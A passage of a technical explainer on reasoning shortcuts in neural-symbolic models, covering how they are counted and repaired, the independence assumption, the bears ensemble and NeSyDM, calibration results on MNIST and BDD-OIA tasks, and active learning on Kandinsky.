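| Kandinsky | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Failed | 7.1 (80% of runs) |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 | Failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Failed | Failed |

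The 35 shortcuts on MNIST-EvenOdd and the intended map add up to 36, which confirms the earlier direct count. Only one of the shortcuts keeps all ten digits distinct, and it exchanges the even and odd digits.

Repair works well on the digit tasks, where one or two constraints are enough. On BDD-OIA it needed 21 constraints for 21 concepts, which is no better than fixing every concept by hand. The failures are puzzling because each new constraint fixes a concept that was still open, so 21 constraints should always be enough, and the researchers allowed 100 rounds. They cite the difficulty of finding the smallest repair, but that shouldn't prevent a larger one from working. The implementation may differ from the published procedure.

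For the tasks without digits, the researchers used only two to eight invented examples, and they also simplified Kandinsky. Adding examples can only remove shortcuts, so a count of zero would have been conclusive, but a count above 10,000 doesn't show that the full dataset allows that many.

Both countrss and the answer-set search require the concept combinations that occur in the training data as input. Researchers who choose the digit pairs know these combinations, but for street photographs someone has to annotate the images or guess. Neither method uses the pixels, so neither can detect an extractor that relies on zebra crossings to recognise pedestrians.

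### Checking a trained model

For an ordinary network, the most direct check is a test set in which the spurious correlation is reversed. On Müller and Berens's chest X-rays, this check exposed a shortcut that a balanced test set missed. It can't find a shortcut that nobody thought to test for. The network's training errors may help identify candidates, as in methods that reweight examples without group labels.

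Testing a neural-symbolic model on new combinations of concepts can reveal a shortcut. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), DeepProbLog was 98.2% accurate on the sums it had seen in MNIST-Half but only 5.8% accurate on other sums of the same digits. This test requires the correct sums but no concept labels. It can't expose every shortcut, though, since a model that swaps 0 and 1 in two-bit XOR still gives the right label for every possible pair.

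A concept confusion matrix does expose that swap and needs only a few test images with concept annotations. The collapse score still does not detect it. In a four-bit XOR experiment from the benchmark suite, DeepProbLog had a label accuracy of 0.99, a concept accuracy of 0.51 and a collapse of only 0.01. Flipping an even number of the four bits never changes the label, and six of the eight ways to do this flip exactly two bits, which would give a concept accuracy of 0.5.

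One can look for shortcuts without annotations by training several models from different starting points and comparing the concepts they learn. If two models disagree about an image, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models may all have learned the same easy shortcut. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) found that models tend to do so unless training pushes them apart strongly enough.

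### Being uncertain about the right concepts

When the annotation that would rule out a shortcut is too expensive, a model's uncertainty can still indicate which of its concepts are doubtful. Marconato and colleagues call this *awareness*. An aware model assigns high confidence to concepts that the data determine and low confidence to those that the data leave open. It should also predict labels as well as before and need no expensive annotation.

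In MNIST-Half, three maps from images to digits fit the training sums. All three assign 0 and 1 correctly. The first also assigns 2, 3 and 4 correctly, the second maps them to 3, 2 and 3, and the third maps them to 4, 1 and 2. An aware model would therefore give the correct digit a probability of one for a picture of a 0 or a 1, and give 2, 3 and 4 a probability of one third each for a picture of a 2.

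This would also help the ambulance whose extractor swaps pedestrians and red lights. If the extractor instead gave "pedestrian" and "red light" equal probability, the ambulance could stop whenever the prediction was uncertain. Awareness makes the failure safer but does not repair it, because the ambulance would also wait at red lights it could have passed.

Many neural-symbolic models can't express the right kind of doubt. Suppose the task is XOR, the true bits are (0, 1) and the label is 1. The label doesn't show which bit is the 1, so the right belief is half on (0, 1) and half on (1, 0). DeepProbLog, as researchers usually set it up, treats the bits as independent. If it gives each bit a probability of ½ of being 1, the result is this:

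| Concept vector | Label | Right belief | Independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

Half of the probability now goes to the wrong label. If p and q are the probabilities that the first and second bits are 1, the probability of the correct label is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

This equals 1 only when the model is certain that one bit is 0 and the other is 1. Training therefore pushes the model to be certain of either (0, 1) or (1, 0), even though the data favor neither.

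*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that the independence assumption biases models towards such deterministic solutions. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves that models with this assumption can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts, in response to some researchers' doubts that the assumption matters much in practice. These models can still represent uncertainty that doesn't affect the label, such as whether a light is red when there is certainly a pedestrian.

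### An ensemble trained to disagree

The method *bears*, short for "be aware of reasoning shortcuts", averages several extractors that fit the labels in different ways. In the XOR case, one extractor could assign all its probability to (0, 1) and another to (1, 0). Each treats the bits as independent, but their average is the correct distribution and assigns no probability to (1, 1).

The method trains the extractors one after another. Extractor number t maximises

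log P(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ p̄) + γ₂ · H(p_t)

Here p_t is the new extractor's distribution over concepts, p̄ is the average over all the extractors so far, including the new one, and H is entropy. The KL term rewards the new extractor for differing from the average. If the first extractor is certain of (0, 1), a second one that agrees gets a KL of 0, while one that is certain of (1, 0) gets ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for two extractors.

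Marconato and colleagues measured the result with the *expected calibration error*. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

On MNIST-Half, bears lowered this error for the concepts from 0.69 to 0.37 for DeepProbLog, from 0.71 to 0.38 for Semantic Loss and from 0.70 to 0.36 for Logic Tensor Networks. Ordinary ensembles lowered it only to 0.64, 0.64 and 0.69. Making models aware of their shortcuts therefore worked more consistently across the three methods than most of the remedies for the shortcuts themselves.

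The ensemble was uncertain about every digit concept except 0. This uncertainty is reasonable even for the concept "1", because one of the three maps labels a 3 as a 1.

The theory may require as many extractors as there are maps, but the experiments used five for the digits and 20 for BDD-OIA. Training is considerably slower. Each MNIST-Half batch took 0.073 seconds for the fifth extractor, compared with 0.011 for plain DeepProbLog, and the other four extractors also need training. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ must be large enough to keep the extractors from settling on one shortcut, but if they are too large, some extractors may fit the labels poorly.

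### Filling in the concepts step by step

*NeSyDM*, the neurosymbolic diffusion model of van Krieken and colleagues, represents the dependence between concepts inside a single model. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them in steps, each of which depends on the concepts already revealed. For XOR, it can set the first bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the first bit is 0, it then sets the second to 1 with certainty. Concepts revealed in the same step are still independent, which keeps the calculations manageable.

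Training uses only the final labels. The model samples a concept vector that fits the label, hides part of it and learns to predict the hidden part. The loss also has a term that rewards predicted concepts that lead to the right label, and another that rewards high entropy, so that the samples cover the different concept vectors that fit. To predict a label, the model samples several concept vectors, applies the rules to each and chooses the most common result.

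The table gives accuracy for the digit tasks and F1 for BDD-OIA, both as percentages. The bears results are for ensembles of DeepProbLog extractors.

| Task and model | Labels | Concepts | Concept calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 69.4 |
| MNIST-Half, bears | 99.2 | 43.3 | 36.8 |
| MNIST-Half, NeSyDM | 99.1 | 71.2 | 4.6 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 70.8 | 0.4 | 81.0 |
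| MNIST-EvenOdd, bears | 92.0 | 0.5 | 28.8 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, NeSyDM | 98.3 | 20.3 | 2.6 |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 63.7 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| BDD-OIA, bears | 60.8 | 19.3 | 16.0 |
| BDD-OIA, NeSyDM | 61.7 | 18.5 | 18.9 |

NeSyDM was far better calibrated than bears on the digits and slightly worse on the driving scenes. The digit results come from a version whose entropy term covers only concept vectors that fit the label, which requires the rules to be in a compact form. With a simpler entropy term, the error on MNIST-Half was 37.9%, no better than that of bears.

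On MNIST-EvenOdd, NeSyDM labels 20.3% of the digits correctly, while DeepProbLog uses one wrong map and labels almost none correctly. NeSyDM's higher accuracy doesn't mean that it learned the right map, because a model that picked uniformly at random from all 36 maps would label about 17% of the digits correctly.

The calibration figures need some caution. A model that is always certain and right 43% of the time should have an error of 57%, so DeepProbLog's 69.4% suggests it was calculated slightly differently. A useless model can also have a low error. If one image in ten shows a pedestrian, an extractor that always gives "pedestrian" a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish images with pedestrians from those without.

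One drawback of NeSyDM is that its three loss terms need weights, which the researchers found critical to performance. It also needs either a compact form of the rules or a label that splits into separate parts. When the label does split, the method can handle large problems. On maps of 30 × 30 cells, where the model has to infer the cost of crossing each cell from the final route alone, NeSyDM found a shortest path in 97.4% of cases, compared with 93.7% for the best earlier method tested.

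### Asking for the most useful concept labels

Awareness can also reduce the amount of annotation that concept supervision requires. If a model is uncertain about exactly the concepts that the data do not determine, its uncertainty shows which images a person should annotate. This is a form of *active learning*, in which the model's predictions determine which labels to request.

Marconato and colleagues tested this on Kandinsky, the task with coloured shapes. They started with labels for ten red squares. In each round they requested the shape and colour of the ten objects for which the model's prediction had the highest entropy. With bears, that prediction is the average of the ensemble's predictions. If one extractor is certain that an object is a red square and another is certain that it is a blue circle, each prediction has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of 0.69.

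With bears, concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 label requests, from a training set of about 36,000 objects. Plain DeepProbLog levelled off at about 75%, the same as choosing objects at random, because it assigned high confidence to wrong concepts too. Neither alternative reached 90%, so the number of labels saved cannot be calculated exactly. The experiment covers only one artificial task, and the saving in labels must be weighed against the extra computation of training five extractors instead of one.

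The choice of objects to label matters because labels that fit the shortcut cannot correct it. One shortcut in this task is to infer shape from colour, by calling every red object a square, every blue one a circle and every yellow one a triangle. Labelling more red squares would therefore leave the shortcut in place, so the labelled set needs at least one counterexample, such as a red circle.
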